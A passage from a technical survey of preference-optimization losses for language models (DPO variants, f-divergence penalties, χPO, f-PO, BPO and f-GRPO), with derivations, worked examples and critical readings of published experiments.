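The exponential loss separates the theories most clearly because it has the same local ratio as the squared loss but behaved like the logistic loss, as its tail would suggest. The hinge loss also fits the tail argument better. Its local ratio implies no regularization, which should have produced the highest KL divergence, but its result was intermediate. This suggests that the whole path matters, since the hinge stops where the truncated quadratic does but pushes at full strength until then. Even for the logistic loss, where the expansion is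 most accurate, the best β was predicted to differ from that of the squared loss by a factor of two, and the observed factor was about ten. However, the peak positions are approximate, and one passage of the paper puts the logistic loss's best β near 1.

The tail probably matters because a preference dataset usually records one label per pair, which a flexible enough network can treat as certain. If many raters judged each pair and 73% preferred the same response, training with the exponential loss would settle close to the squared loss's target.

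At small β, the six losses reached nearly the same KL divergence. The slopes in the table may explain this. At β = 0.01, a margin of 10 means z = 0.1, where the slope of every loss except the hinge has fallen by only 5 to 10% from its initial value. All six losses are then almost straight lines, and the number of training steps limits how far the policy moves.

A second evaluation gave less support to the theory. Tang and colleagues trained on the original human labels and used PaLM-2, a Google language model, to compare each policy's summaries with those of the SFT model on 2,000 examples. Almost every loss did best with β between 0.1 and 1, at similar win rates, and the losses were roughly equal in direct matches at β = 0.1. The gap between the best β of the squared and logistic losses did not reappear. In both evaluations, the choice of β affected quality more than the choice of ℓ.

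### Later evidence

The nearest independent test is the 2024 study of over-optimization by Rafailov and colleagues, which used models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and GPT-4 as judge. IPO's lower KL divergence at a given β agrees with both theories. The hinge loss performed much like DPO, even though its slope vanishes at z = 1, and its best β in the experiments of Tang and colleagues was near 10. These two results suggest that a flat tail alone adds little regularization. No ℓ in the study fixed offline regularization's failure to control sequences outside the dataset. In a toy problem with a single preference pair, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability onto such sequences.

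No one seems to have repeated the full six-loss sweep in 2025 or 2026, and later work mostly assumes its result. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* cites the similar curves as a reason to expect findings about IPO to hold, to some extent, for other losses. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) develops a theory of mislabelled data for the hinge loss and for GPO losses that have a negative slope at zero and a bounded second derivative.

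The most relevant recent result concerns β itself. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, points out that β also multiplies the gradient, so lowering it slows training as well as loosening the regularization. Suppose training effectively stops once the gradient on a pair, β · σ(−βρ), falls below some tolerance ε. The margin at that point is

ρ = (1/β) · log(β/ε − 1).

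If β is below 2ε, the policy never moves. The margin is largest when β is about 4.6ε and declines at larger β. Kruzhilov found this pattern when training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with plain gradient descent. The KL divergence per token was 0.83 at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01, and at the smallest β the policy hardly left the reference model. Optimizers that rescale each update hide much of the effect unless β is very small. Tang and colleagues used such an optimizer, and KL divergence fell as β rose in their logistic runs, so the effect probably does not explain their ranking of the losses.

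With plain gradient descent, however, how the loss is written matters even when the optimum is the same. At the start of training, the slope of the IPO loss with respect to the margin ρ is −2β in GPO's form, (βρ − 1)², and −1/τ in the original, (ρ − 1/(2τ))². Halving the coefficient (β or τ) doubles the target margin in both forms, but it halves the first updates in GPO's form and doubles them in the original.

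## Replacing the KL penalty with other divergences

GPO varies the loss on the margin and keeps RLHF's penalty, β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). In *Beyond Reverse KL*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) introduced f-DPO, which keeps DPO's logistic loss but derives it from an objective with a different penalty. They hoped to preserve diversity, because models trained with RLHF tend to produce a narrow range of responses and the KL penalty is one suspected cause.

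Methods such as f-PO and the Bregman objectives of *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) use divergences to fit the policy to a target rather than to replace the KL penalty. The Bregman objectives have the same optimum as DPO.

### From a divergence to a loss

Write u(y) for the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), whose logarithm is the log-ratio. An f-divergence averages a convex function f of this ratio over the reference model's responses:

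D_f(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ f(u(y)) ], with y drawn from π_ref.

Choosing f(u) = u log u gives the KL divergence used in RLHF, known in this literature as the reverse KL. Choosing f(u) = −log u swaps the two distributions and gives the forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π). The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence compares both distributions with their average. The α-divergences, with α between 0 and 1, interpolate between reverse and forward KL.

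The policy now has to maximize E[r(x,y)] − β · D_f(π ‖ π_ref), subject to two constraints: its probabilities sum to one, and none is negative. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, the standard optimality conditions for problems with such constraints, attach a multiplier λ to the sum and a multiplier ν(y) ≥ 0 to each response's probability. At the optimum, every response satisfies

r(x,y) − β · f′(u(y)) − λ + ν(y) = 0.

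All responses to a prompt share the same λ, so subtracting one reward from the other cancels it, as it did β log Z(x) in DPO. The multipliers ν(y) can differ between the two responses and would not cancel. However, the conditions also require ν(y) · π(y|x) = 0, so ν(y) is zero for any response that the optimal policy can produce. The derivation therefore works if the optimal policy gives every response positive probability.

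Wang and colleagues ensure this by requiring that f′ is undefined at zero. For the divergences they use, f′ falls to −∞ as u approaches zero, so giving an excluded response a little probability always improves the objective. They also require f′ to be invertible, so that each value of f′ belongs to a single ratio. The reward is then β · f′(u(y)) + λ, and the loss is

L = −E[ log σ( β · f′(u(y_w)) − β · f′(u(y_l)) ) ].

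The reward formula can fail when f′ is finite at zero. For the chi-squared divergence, f(u) = ½(u − 1)², so f′(u) = u − 1 and f′(0) = −1. If the reference model gives two responses probability ½ each, their rewards differ by 1, and β = 0.1, the formula requires probability ratios that differ by 10. But the ratios must add up to 2, so the optimal policy gives the worse response zero probability. The formula then recovers a reward difference of only 0.2, and ν accounts for the other 0.8. Total variation distance also fails, because its f′ takes only two values and so has no inverse.

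Wang and colleagues first tried dividing by a normalizer Z(x), as DPO does, which left Z(x) inside f′. That form is correct only for the reverse KL. Adding a constant to every reward cannot change the optimal policy, and for other divergences the constant can be absorbed by changing λ but not by changing Z(x).

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, showed that f need not be convex. If f′ has a limit at zero, the derivation works exactly when that limit is −∞. However, when f is not convex, a policy that satisfies the reward equation may not be optimal for that reward, as it always is when f is convex.

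### The worked pair under each divergence

In the worked pair, the chosen response has a ratio of 1.5 and the rejected one 0.75.

| Divergence | f′(u) | As u falls to 0 | As u grows | Difference in f′ on the worked pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | log u + 1 | −∞, slowly | ∞, slowly | 0.693 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | 2 − 2/√u | −∞, faster | at most 2 | 0.676 |
| Forward KL | −1/u | −∞, fastest | at most 0 | 0.667 |
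| Jensen-Shannon | log(2u/(1 + u)) | −∞, slowly | at most 0.693 | 0.336 |

At β = 0.1, the losses are 0.659 for reverse KL, 0.660 for forward KL and 0.676 for JS. The JS loss falls about half as far below log 2 ≈ 0.693 as the other two because its f′ has half the slope near u = 1. Close to the reference model, a JS penalty therefore acts like a reverse KL penalty with half the β, so a comparison at equal β is between penalties of different strengths.

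Except for reverse KL, these losses are not functions of the margin, so they fall outside the GPO family. Lowering both probabilities to 0.01, which gives ratios of 0.5 and 0.25, leaves the DPO loss unchanged but raises the difference in f′ to 2 for forward KL and to 0.511 for JS. The forward KL and JS losses therefore decrease when the two probabilities fall together.

The gradient shows the same asymmetry. It weights the gradient of each response's log-probability by u · f″(u), which is 1 for reverse KL, 1/u for forward KL and 1/(1 + u) for JS. For the pair in the worked example, forward KL gives twice as much weight to lowering the rejected response's log-probability as to raising the chosen one's.

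### What small and large ratios predict

Textbooks describe the reverse KL as mode-seeking, because it favours a policy that concentrates on a few good responses, and the forward KL as mass-covering, because it penalises a policy that drops any response the reference model would produce. Two cases illustrate this, both with β = 0.1 and a reward difference of 1. In the first, two responses are equally likely under the reference model. In the second, one response has a reference probability of one in a million and a reward 1 higher than that of every other response.

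| Penalty | Probability of the worse of two equally likely responses | Probability of the one-in-a-million response |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.0045% | 2.2% |
| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | 1.5% | 96% |
| Forward KL | 4.7% | 90% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.0015% | 99.995% |

Forward KL leaves the worse response with non-negligible probability because −1/u drops so steeply as u falls that a modest cut in probability accounts for the whole reward difference. But in the second case, −1/u cannot rise above zero, however large u becomes. A difference of 10 therefore requires pushing every other response below a tenth of its reference probability, which leaves at least 90% for the rare one. A mass-covering penalty thus preserves responses the reference model would write, but it does little to stop the policy from concentrating probability on one the reference model almost never writes.

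JS resembles reverse KL at small ratios and forward KL at large ones. Doubling its β to match the others near u = 1 gives 0.23% in the first case and 99.3% in the second. *Balancing Performance and Diversity in GRPO Autoregressive Text-to-Image Post-Training* (2026) applies these divergences token by token in online training of image generators and also finds that forward KL restrains large ratios too weakly. It ranks JS between the two KL divergences, but that ranking is partly due to constants in f′, which cancel in a preference pair.

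The table of f′ suggests that forward KL should fit preferences less strongly. Raising the chosen response's probability can add at most 1 to its score, so most of the learning has to come from lowering the probability of rejected responses.

Wang and colleagues prove that two policies that are close in divergence have similar calibration errors, where calibration is how well a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. For the KL divergence, the errors differ by at most the average of 2√(2·KL) over prompts. Because a calibration error cannot exceed 1, this bound guarantees nothing once the KL divergence reaches 0.125, and Tang and colleagues measured values of 0.3 to 30 in their summarization runs. The theorem also does not rank the divergences at any distance.

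### The 2023 experiments

Wang and colleagues first trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, comparing f-DPO with PPO under the same divergences. Although PPO had access to the true reward, a sentiment classifier, and they tried four penalty coefficients, f-DPO reached higher reward at a given divergence. PPO became unstable when they subtracted the forward KL or JS penalty from the reward, because those penalties vary over a much wider range than the reverse KL penalty. Using a separate penalty term worked better. Among the f-DPO models, reverse KL gave the least spread-out predictions, as measured by entropy, and forward KL gave the most.

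The main test used a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters and Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. For each test prompt, Wang and colleagues sampled 25 responses at temperature 1. In the table, distinct-2 is the share of two-word sequences that are unique.

| Penalty | Accuracy | Entropy | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.151 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.159 |
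| α = 0.3 | 59.8% | 12.85 | 0.199 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.7% | 12.90 | 0.206 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.4% | 12.98 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.210 |

As predicted, diversity broadly rises and accuracy broadly falls as the divergence moves towards forward KL. All six accuracies are multiples of 1/256, which suggests a test set of 256 pairs and a standard error of about 3 percentage points. If so, reverse KL and JS differ by a single pair, and forward KL is barely distinguishable from chance.

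It is less clear whether the divergence itself increases diversity. A policy that has learned less stays closer to the reference model and keeps more of that model's variety, whatever the penalty. Wang and colleagues report one result per divergence here, so DPO with a larger β might have reached the same mix of accuracy and diversity. Sampling temperature also had a much larger effect than the choice of divergence. At temperature 1.4, distinct-2 for the reverse KL model was 0.657, three times the figure for forward KL at temperature 1, although some of that variety may be nonsense.

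They also used GPT-4 to judge answers to MT-Bench, which consists of open-ended, multi-turn questions. f-DPO matched or beat PPO under each divergence. JS beat reverse KL despite its slightly lower accuracy, and forward KL came last. The answers were weak. In one published example, the winning JS model explains protein synthesis by repeating the same sentence about ribosomes until the excerpt ends.

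Wang and colleagues measured calibration by testing how well the model's probabilities predicted the preferred response in a pair. Calibration error grew during training under every divergence, but more slowly with a larger β (they tried 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9). This supports regularization in general more than any particular divergence.

### χPO and the cost of large ratios

None of the divergences in f-DPO penalizes large ratios more heavily than reverse KL does. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that even reverse KL is too weak there and that this weakness causes over-optimization. Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. It replaces log u with the link function

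φ(u) = u + log u.

The link comes from adding the chi-squared and KL divergences, which gives f(u) = ½(u − 1)² + u log u. The chi-squared part supplies the linear term. The KL part keeps every probability above zero, which the f-DPO derivation requires and the chi-squared divergence alone does not ensure. Any KL weight greater than 0 and at most 1 gives the same theoretical guarantee. χPO also clips the scaled score difference so that no pair's implied reward difference exceeds what the problem allows.

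On the worked pair, the difference in φ is 0.75 + 0.693 = 1.443. If both probabilities fell to 0.01, the difference would drop to 0.943. χPO's loss therefore rises when the two probabilities shrink together, whereas the forward KL and JS losses fall.

The linear term matters most at large ratios. Raising u from 100 to 200 adds 0.69 to the log-ratio but 100.69 to φ, so as the ratio grows, the χPO loss on a pair nears zero long before the DPO loss does. When rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal policy under χPO's penalty raises a response's probability by a factor of at most about 1 + R/β, compared with up to e^(R/β) under reverse KL. In the second case above, the one-in-a-million response rises to about nine in a million under χPO's penalty, compared with 2.2% under reverse KL. In the first case, the worse response keeps a probability of 0.03% under χPO's penalty.

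Limiting large ratios keeps the policy from amplifying errors in the fitted reward. If the preference data come from the reference model, they contain few examples of responses that the model rarely writes, so the fitted reward for those responses is unreliable. A policy that writes such a response a thousand times as often as the reference model gives the error in its reward a thousand times the weight. Huang and colleagues show that the chi-squared divergence bounds how much the average reward error can grow as the policy moves away from the data. Penalizing this divergence makes the policy pessimistic, meaning that it avoids responses whose high estimated rewards are unreliable.

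They illustrate this with four responses and a dataset of n pairs. A safe response has a reference probability of ½ and a true reward of ½. Two rare responses have a probability of 1/(2n) each; one has a reward of 1 and the other 0, and the learner is not told which is which. The fourth response has the remaining probability and a reward of 0. With n = 100, there is about a 13% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. If that happens and the learner guesses their rewards the wrong way round, the DPO policy at β = 0.1 puts 60% of its probability on the rare response with zero reward. Its average reward is 0.20, less than the reference model's 0.255. The χPO policy puts 3% on that response and 93% on the safe one, and its average reward is 0.47.

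The general guarantee bounds how far the expected true reward of χPO's policy can fall below that of any other policy. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs and grows with the square root of the other policy's coverage coefficient, which is the average of u over that policy's own responses. A policy that mostly writes what the reference model might write has a small coefficient, so χPO needs little data to do nearly as well. DPO's known guarantees depend on the worst-covered policy that the network can represent, even when a good, well-covered policy exists.

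The assumptions are demanding:

- Bradley-Terry holds, with rewards in a bounded range.
- Both responses in every pair are independent samples from the reference model, which is often false of public datasets.
- The network can represent the optimal policy under χPO's penalty, and training finds the best policy in its class.
- The differences in implicit reward between responses are bounded.
- β suits the named policy's coverage, which nobody knows in advance. A β chosen without that knowledge gives a weaker guarantee, proportional to the coefficient itself.

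The number of pairs needed also grows with e^(4R), where R is the reward range. This factor is about 55 when R is 1 and about 500 million when R is 5. Huang and colleagues attribute this growth to the Bradley-Terry model. The result shows how the error scales, but nobody could use it to decide how large a dataset should be.

In their small language-model test, they trained a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters on the Reddit summarization data and measured win rates against a baseline, using three random seeds and GPT-4o as the judge.

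| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO deteriorated far less when training ran long or β was small. At each method's best setting the two tied, since the standard errors were 1.3 and 2.1 points. Equal β also favours χPO in a test of robustness. Near the reference model, φ changes twice as fast as the log-ratio, so χPO starts out like DPO with twice the β and regularizes more strongly still at large ratios. The KL divergences confirm that χPO stayed much closer to the reference model at the same β. The experiment shows that χPO is easier to tune, but it does not show that χPO reaches a quality that well-tuned DPO cannot.

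### Private and corrupted labels

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Square χPO*, adapt χPO to labels that are wrong or deliberately noisy. They keep its link and replace the logarithmic loss with a squared error on probabilities. If z is the scaled and clipped score difference, the model predicts that the recorded winner wins with probability σ(z), and the loss is (1 − σ(z))². This is the Savage loss from the GPO table, applied to a different score. They choose it because it is robust to wrong labels, since it never exceeds 1, while the logistic loss has no upper limit.

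Square χPO also has to correct for the noise added to protect raters' privacy. In randomized response, a classic technique for sensitive surveys, each rater's label is randomly either kept or flipped before anyone collects it. At a privacy level of ε = 1, a label has a 73% chance of being kept. With labels coded as +1 and −1, the flips shrink the average label to 46% of its true value, so Square χPO multiplies every label by 2.16 to compensate.

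Zhou, Wu and colleagues prove that when labels flip at random, the error still falls with the square root of the number of pairs and still depends only on the coverage of the comparison policy. They also allow an adversary to choose a fraction of the labels. The bounds are worse if this corruption happens after the privacy step, because the correction magnifies the corrupted labels along with the rest. Another version protects the prompts and responses as well as the labels. These results are theoretical and rely on most of χPO's assumptions.

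### Retests in 2026

Pipano and colleagues ran the most direct retest of χPO. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the Reddit summarization data for four passes with β = 0.01, updating only a small set of added weights, and used GPT-4 to compare the results with the original model's outputs. They also tested their own method, SquaredPO, which uses the non-convex generator f(u) = ½(log u)².

| Passes over the data | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
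|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

A competing group also found, on a larger model, that χPO resists over-optimization and that the methods tie at the best setting. After one pass, the three methods also had length-corrected scores within half a point of each other on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of single-turn instructions. But a model that training had hardly changed would also have a win rate near 50%. Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings and did not tune them for SquaredPO, so this experiment, too, compares the methods at equal β.

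The SquaredPO paper attributes the method's stability to the location of f's minimum. DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, and the paper proves that a penalty restricted to dataset responses can favour this when the minimum is below u = 1. The minimum is at about 0.37 for DPO's u log u and at 1 for SquaredPO's ½(log u)². However, this criterion depends on how f is written. The function u log u − u + 1 has its minimum at 1, yet it defines the same KL divergence and DPO loss as u log u.

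The slope of SquaredPO's link function, which is (log u)/u, is a better explanation. When the chosen response has a ratio of u = 0.5 and the rejected one has a ratio of 0.25, the score difference is 4.16, compared with 0.69 under DPO. The gradient for a pair whose probabilities have both fallen therefore fades after much less further change. The link peaks at u = 2.7, beyond which the loss no longer raises the chosen response's probability. In the experiment, among chosen responses whose probability fell during the first pass, it kept falling in each later pass for 99.6% under DPO and 4.2% under SquaredPO.

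The predictions about diversity and calibration have had less scrutiny. A 2026 comparison of pairwise and pointwise losses, covered later, includes a score based on the forward KL, but the evidence that forward KL preserves variety in offline preference training appears to come mainly from the 2023 experiments. A decisive test would require tuning β separately for each divergence and comparing diversity at equal quality.

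## Matching the optimal policy under different divergences

f-PO and Bregman preference optimization (BPO), unlike f-DPO, use a divergence to measure how far the policy is from a fixed target. f-PO and BPO both contain DPO as a special case. The f-divergence optimizer uses the divergence to measure how much chosen responses differ from rejected ones.

### f-PO: two distributions and a pairwise loss

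Han, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *f-PO*, compare two distributions over responses:

q_θ(y) ∝ π_θ(y)^β · π_ref(y)^(1−β) and q*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)).

The objective is D_f(q_θ ‖ q*), the average of f(q_θ/q*) over responses drawn from q*. Here q_θ is the reference model reweighted by the exponential of the implicit reward, and q* is the reference model reweighted by the exponential of the true reward. The two distributions match when the rewards differ only by a constant, which makes π_θ the optimal policy of RLHF. If f is strictly convex around 1, the divergence is zero only when the distributions match, so every such f gives the same minimizer.

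The policy and target distributions cannot be normalized over all possible responses, so f-PO normalizes them over K responses sampled from the reference model. With two responses, the policy's probabilities become σ(βρ) and 1 − σ(βρ), and the target probabilities become σ(r_w − r_l) and 1 − σ(r_w − r_l). If a reward model supplies r, every f-divergence is still minimized at βρ = r_w − r_l.

Most datasets contain only labels. Han and colleagues then set the target to 1 − ε for the chosen response and ε for the rejected one, with ε = 0.001 in their first experiments. Writing s for σ(βρ), the loss on a pair is

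(1 − ε) · f( s/(1 − ε) ) + ε · f( (1 − s)/ε ).

With f(u) = −log u, this is −(1 − ε) log s − ε log(1 − s) plus a constant, which becomes the DPO loss as ε goes to zero. With f(u) = u log u, it is

s · log( s/(1 − ε) ) + (1 − s) · log( (1 − s)/ε ),

the loss of efficient exact optimization (EXO), which Ji and colleagues proposed in 2024. A family of α-divergences connects the two, with EXO at α = 0 and DPO at α = 1.

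DPO therefore minimizes a forward KL divergence, from the target to the policy, although f-DPO derives DPO from a reverse KL penalty. The two descriptions are compatible because the forward divergence compares the policy with the target, while the reverse KL penalty compares it with the reference model. Han and colleagues swap the names "forward" and "reverse".

### How labels move the optimum

Replacing rewards with labels breaks the shared optimum. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* raises this objection using Jeffrey's divergence, which adds the two KL divergences, but EXO allows an exact calculation. If a fraction p of raters prefers the first response of an isolated pair, the expected EXO loss is lowest at

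βρ = (2p − 1) · log( (1 − ε)/ε ).

With ε = 0.001, the logarithm is 6.9. For a 73% majority, the best βρ is then 3.2 under EXO, compared with about 1 under DPO, which would reach 3.2 only with a 96% majority. The best value under EXO is proportional to 2p − 1, as in IPO, so on an isolated pair EXO has the same optimum as IPO with a β 6.9 times smaller. This optimum also depends on ε, which Han and colleagues introduced only to avoid numerical problems.

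EXO also weights pairs differently. Like the Savage loss, it has a very small gradient on pairs that the policy gets badly wrong. The slope of its loss with respect to z = βρ is s(1 − s)(z − 6.9), which has magnitude 1.7 at z = 0 but only 0.08 at z = −5.

### What the f-PO experiments tested

Han and colleagues first trained Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters. They copied the DPO and EXO results from the EXO paper. GPT-4 judged one response to each of 100 prompts, in both orders, which gives a standard error of up to 5 percentage points.

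| Win rate, trained on labels | DPO | EXO | f-PO, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, against SFT model | 57.0% | 83.0% | 84.0% |
| Summaries, against chosen response | 30.5% | 55.0% | 61.5% |
| Dialogue, against SFT model | 58.0% | 73.0% | 80.5% |
| Dialogue, against chosen response | 37.0% | 51.0% | 56.0% |

The lead over DPO is large, but much of it may come from the baseline. In the BPO experiments, all methods were trained from one SFT model on the same kind of dialogue data. DPO won 71.5% of comparisons against the SFT model, EXO won 70.5%, and f-PO with α = 0.1 won 75.5%.

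For larger models, Han and colleagues combined f-PO with SimPO, which drops the reference model and replaces βρ with βΔ − γ, where Δ is the difference in average log-probability per token and γ is a target margin. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult queries.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, SimPO | AlpacaEval 2, f-PO | Arena-Hard, SimPO | Arena-Hard, f-PO |
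|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 21.5% | 23.7% | 16.6% | 16.8% |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | 32.1% | 32.9% | 21.0% | 21.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 22.0% | 23.5% | 23.4% | 28.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct | 44.7% | 45.3% | 33.8% | 33.5% |

These results provide little evidence about the effect of the divergence. The best α was 0.1 in the dialogue test, but the benchmark runs used 0.99 in three settings and 0.925 in the fourth. For small ε, the slope of the α-loss is that of the logistic loss multiplied by s^(1−α)/α. At α = 0.99, this factor stays within 1.5% of 1 whenever s exceeds 0.1, so the loss is nearly the same as SimPO's. Han and colleagues also reported the best result over a range of α and took the SimPO figures from the original SimPO paper. Tuning and chance are more likely than the divergence to explain the gains, including the 4.8 points on Arena-Hard.

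### BPO: matching ratios

BPO keeps DPO's optimum without a reward model by matching a ratio instead of a distribution. Define

R_θ = e^(−βρ) and R_data = (1 − p)/p,

where p is the probability that raters prefer y_w to y_l. On the worked pair, R_θ is 0.933. The two ratios are equal when βρ is the log-odds of p, which is DPO's optimum.

A Bregman divergence measures the mismatch. For a strictly convex function h, it is

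B_h(a, b) = h(a) − h(b) − h′(b) · (a − b),

the gap at a between h and the straight line that touches h at b. It is zero only when a = b. BPO averages B_h(R_data, R_θ) over the recorded pairs.

Nobody knows R_data, but the loss can do without it. Apart from a constant, R_data appears only in the term −h′(R_θ) · R_data. Raters choose y_w over y_l with probability p, and p · R_data is 1 − p, the probability of the opposite choice. An average over pairs recorded in the opposite order can therefore replace this term. Swapping the responses turns R_θ into 1/R_θ, which gives the loss

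R_θ · h′(R_θ) − h(R_θ) − h′(1/R_θ).

Choosing h(R) = ½[R log R − (1 + R) log(1 + R)] yields log(1 + R_θ), the DPO loss. By the BPO theorem, every strictly convex, twice differentiable h gives a loss with the same optimal policy as DPO if the policy is flexible enough and both outcomes of every comparison have positive probability.

Since R_θ depends only on βρ, every BPO loss is also a margin loss ℓ(z). Its derivative satisfies ℓ′(−z) = e^z · ℓ′(z), which puts the minimum at the log-odds. The Savage loss meets this condition and belongs to the family, with h″(R) = 1/(1 + R)³.

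The paper's preferred member is scaled Basu's power divergence (SBA). Its slope has size ¼(e^(−(λ+1)z) + e^(λz)), where λ is adjustable:

| Size of the slope | z = −2 | z = 0 | z = 2 | z = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| SBA, λ = −0.5 | 1.36 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| SBA, λ = 0 | 2.10 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| SBA, λ = 1.2 | 20.4 | 0.50 | 2.76 | 30.4 |

At λ = −0.5, the loss is exactly e^(−βρ/2), which is GPO's exponential loss with half the β. At positive λ, the push eventually grows as a pair becomes better separated. The dialogue experiments clipped R_θ at 0.01 to keep training stable. If clipping blocks the gradient, as it normally does, the push stops at z = 4.6.

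### Fidelity and diversity under BPO

The main comparison used Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters, dialogue data and β = 0.1 for every method. GPT-4 compared responses to 100 prompts, and entropy measured how varied the predictions were.

| Method | Win rate against chosen response | Win rate against SFT model | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 48.5% | 71.5% | 2.80 |
| f-DPO, forward KL | 34.5% | 55.5% | 3.35 |
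| f-DPO, Jensen-Shannon | 52.0% | 70.0% | 2.72 |
| f-PO, EXO | 49.5% | 70.5% | 2.32 |
| f-PO, Jensen-Shannon | 54.5% | 76.0% | 2.53 |
| BPO, λ = 0, unscaled | 48.5% | 71.5% | 2.90 |
| BPO, λ = 1, unscaled | 50.5% | 72.5% | 2.91 |
| BPO, SBA, λ = 1.2 | 57.0% | 77.0% | 3.01 |

The f-DPO results add a second, small piece of evidence that a forward KL penalty preserves variety but weakens preference learning. The f-PO variants lost variety, while SBA improved on DPO in both variety and preference learning.

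However, the winning λ was the best of eight values, whose win rates against the chosen response ranged from 46% to 57%. The results also appear noisy. At λ = 1, the scaled and unscaled losses differ only by a factor of 8, which the RMSprop optimizer largely cancels, so their win rates should have been similar, but they were 56.5% and 50.5%. This 6-point gap is not much smaller than SBA's 8.5-point lead over DPO, so the experiment cannot establish that the choice of h caused the lead.

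On summarization with the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, BPO using SBA with λ = −0.5 beat the chosen summaries 61% of the time, compared with 47% for DPO, again on 100 examples. Apart from clipping, this loss is the same as the exponential loss, for which Tang and colleagues had found only a slight lead in a sweep over many values of β.

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, BPO modified SimPO with a mixture of SBA and the logistic loss. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 53.7% to 55.9%, with a standard error of about 1.5 points. The rise on Arena-Hard, from 36.5% to 38.0%, lies within the reported 95% confidence interval.

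### Losses as divergence estimators

Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, start from the data instead of a target policy. Let D⁺ be the distribution of chosen responses with their prompts and D⁻ that of rejected ones. An f-divergence between them has a variational formula, which turns it into a maximization:

D_f(D⁺ ‖ D⁻) = max over T of { E_{D⁺}[T] − E_{D⁻}[f*(T)] }, where f*(t) = max over u of { ut − f(u) }.

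T is any function that scores a prompt and response, as long as f*(T) is finite. (Strictly, both maxima are suprema, which T or u may only approach.) The best T is f′(u), where u is now the ratio of a response's probability under D⁺ to that under D⁻. The f-divergence optimizer (FDO) sets T = g(r_θ), where r_θ is the implicit reward and g is an increasing link function that keeps T in the allowed range. Its loss is

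−E_{D⁺}[g(r_θ)] + E_{D⁻}[f*(g(r_θ))].

This loss is pointwise, so it needs no matched pairs. With f(u) = −log u and the link g(r) = −e^(−r), it becomes the average of e^(−r_θ) over chosen responses plus the average of r_θ over rejected ones, up to a constant.

Haldar and colleagues place two existing pointwise methods in this framework. At their minima, Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) estimates total variation distance and binary classifier optimization (BCO) estimates Jensen-Shannon divergence. DPO does not estimate any standard divergence, and Haldar and colleagues could only bound its loss in terms of total variation. When they simulated two normal distributions and moved the means apart, the quantity DPO estimates levelled off first, while the KL divergence was the most sensitive to large separations. They therefore proposed a KL-based loss for safety training, where acceptable and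 harmful responses should end up far apart.

The theory allows the implicit reward r_θ to be any function, but a policy's probabilities must sum to one, so e^(r_θ/β) must average exactly 1 under the reference model. Suppose there are only two possible responses, each with probability 0.5 under the reference model. One is four times as common among chosen responses as among rejected ones, and the other is a quarter as common. With β = 1 and f(u) = −log u, the optimum would require the policy to give them probabilities of 2 and 0.125, which is impossible, so the loss cannot reach the negative divergence. KTO and BCO include an adjustable reference point that can correct some of this mismatch, but in pairwise losses such a constant cancels.

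### From labels to computed rewards: f-GRPO

*f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to tasks where a program can score answers during training, such as mathematics. The usual method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to each question and computes each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group average, divided by the standard deviation. GRPO then raises the probability of answers with positive advantages and lowers that of the rest.

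f-GRPO turns this group into substitutes for D⁺ and D⁻:

1. It assigns answers with above-average reward to the aligned side and the others to the unaligned side.
2. It weights each answer by a softmax, meaning that it exponentiates a score and divides by the group's total. The score is r − log π_old on the aligned side and −r − log π_old on the unaligned side, where π_old is the policy that produced the answers.
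3. It applies g(r_θ) to aligned answers and f*(g(r_θ)) to unaligned ones, as FDO does, and multiplies each term by the answer's advantage and a constant.

The −log π_old term corrects for how often the policy samples each answer. As written, it can outweigh the reward. A difference of 10 in log-probability, which is small for long answers, changes the weight by a factor of 22,000, while raising the reward from 0 to 1 multiplies it by at most 2.7.

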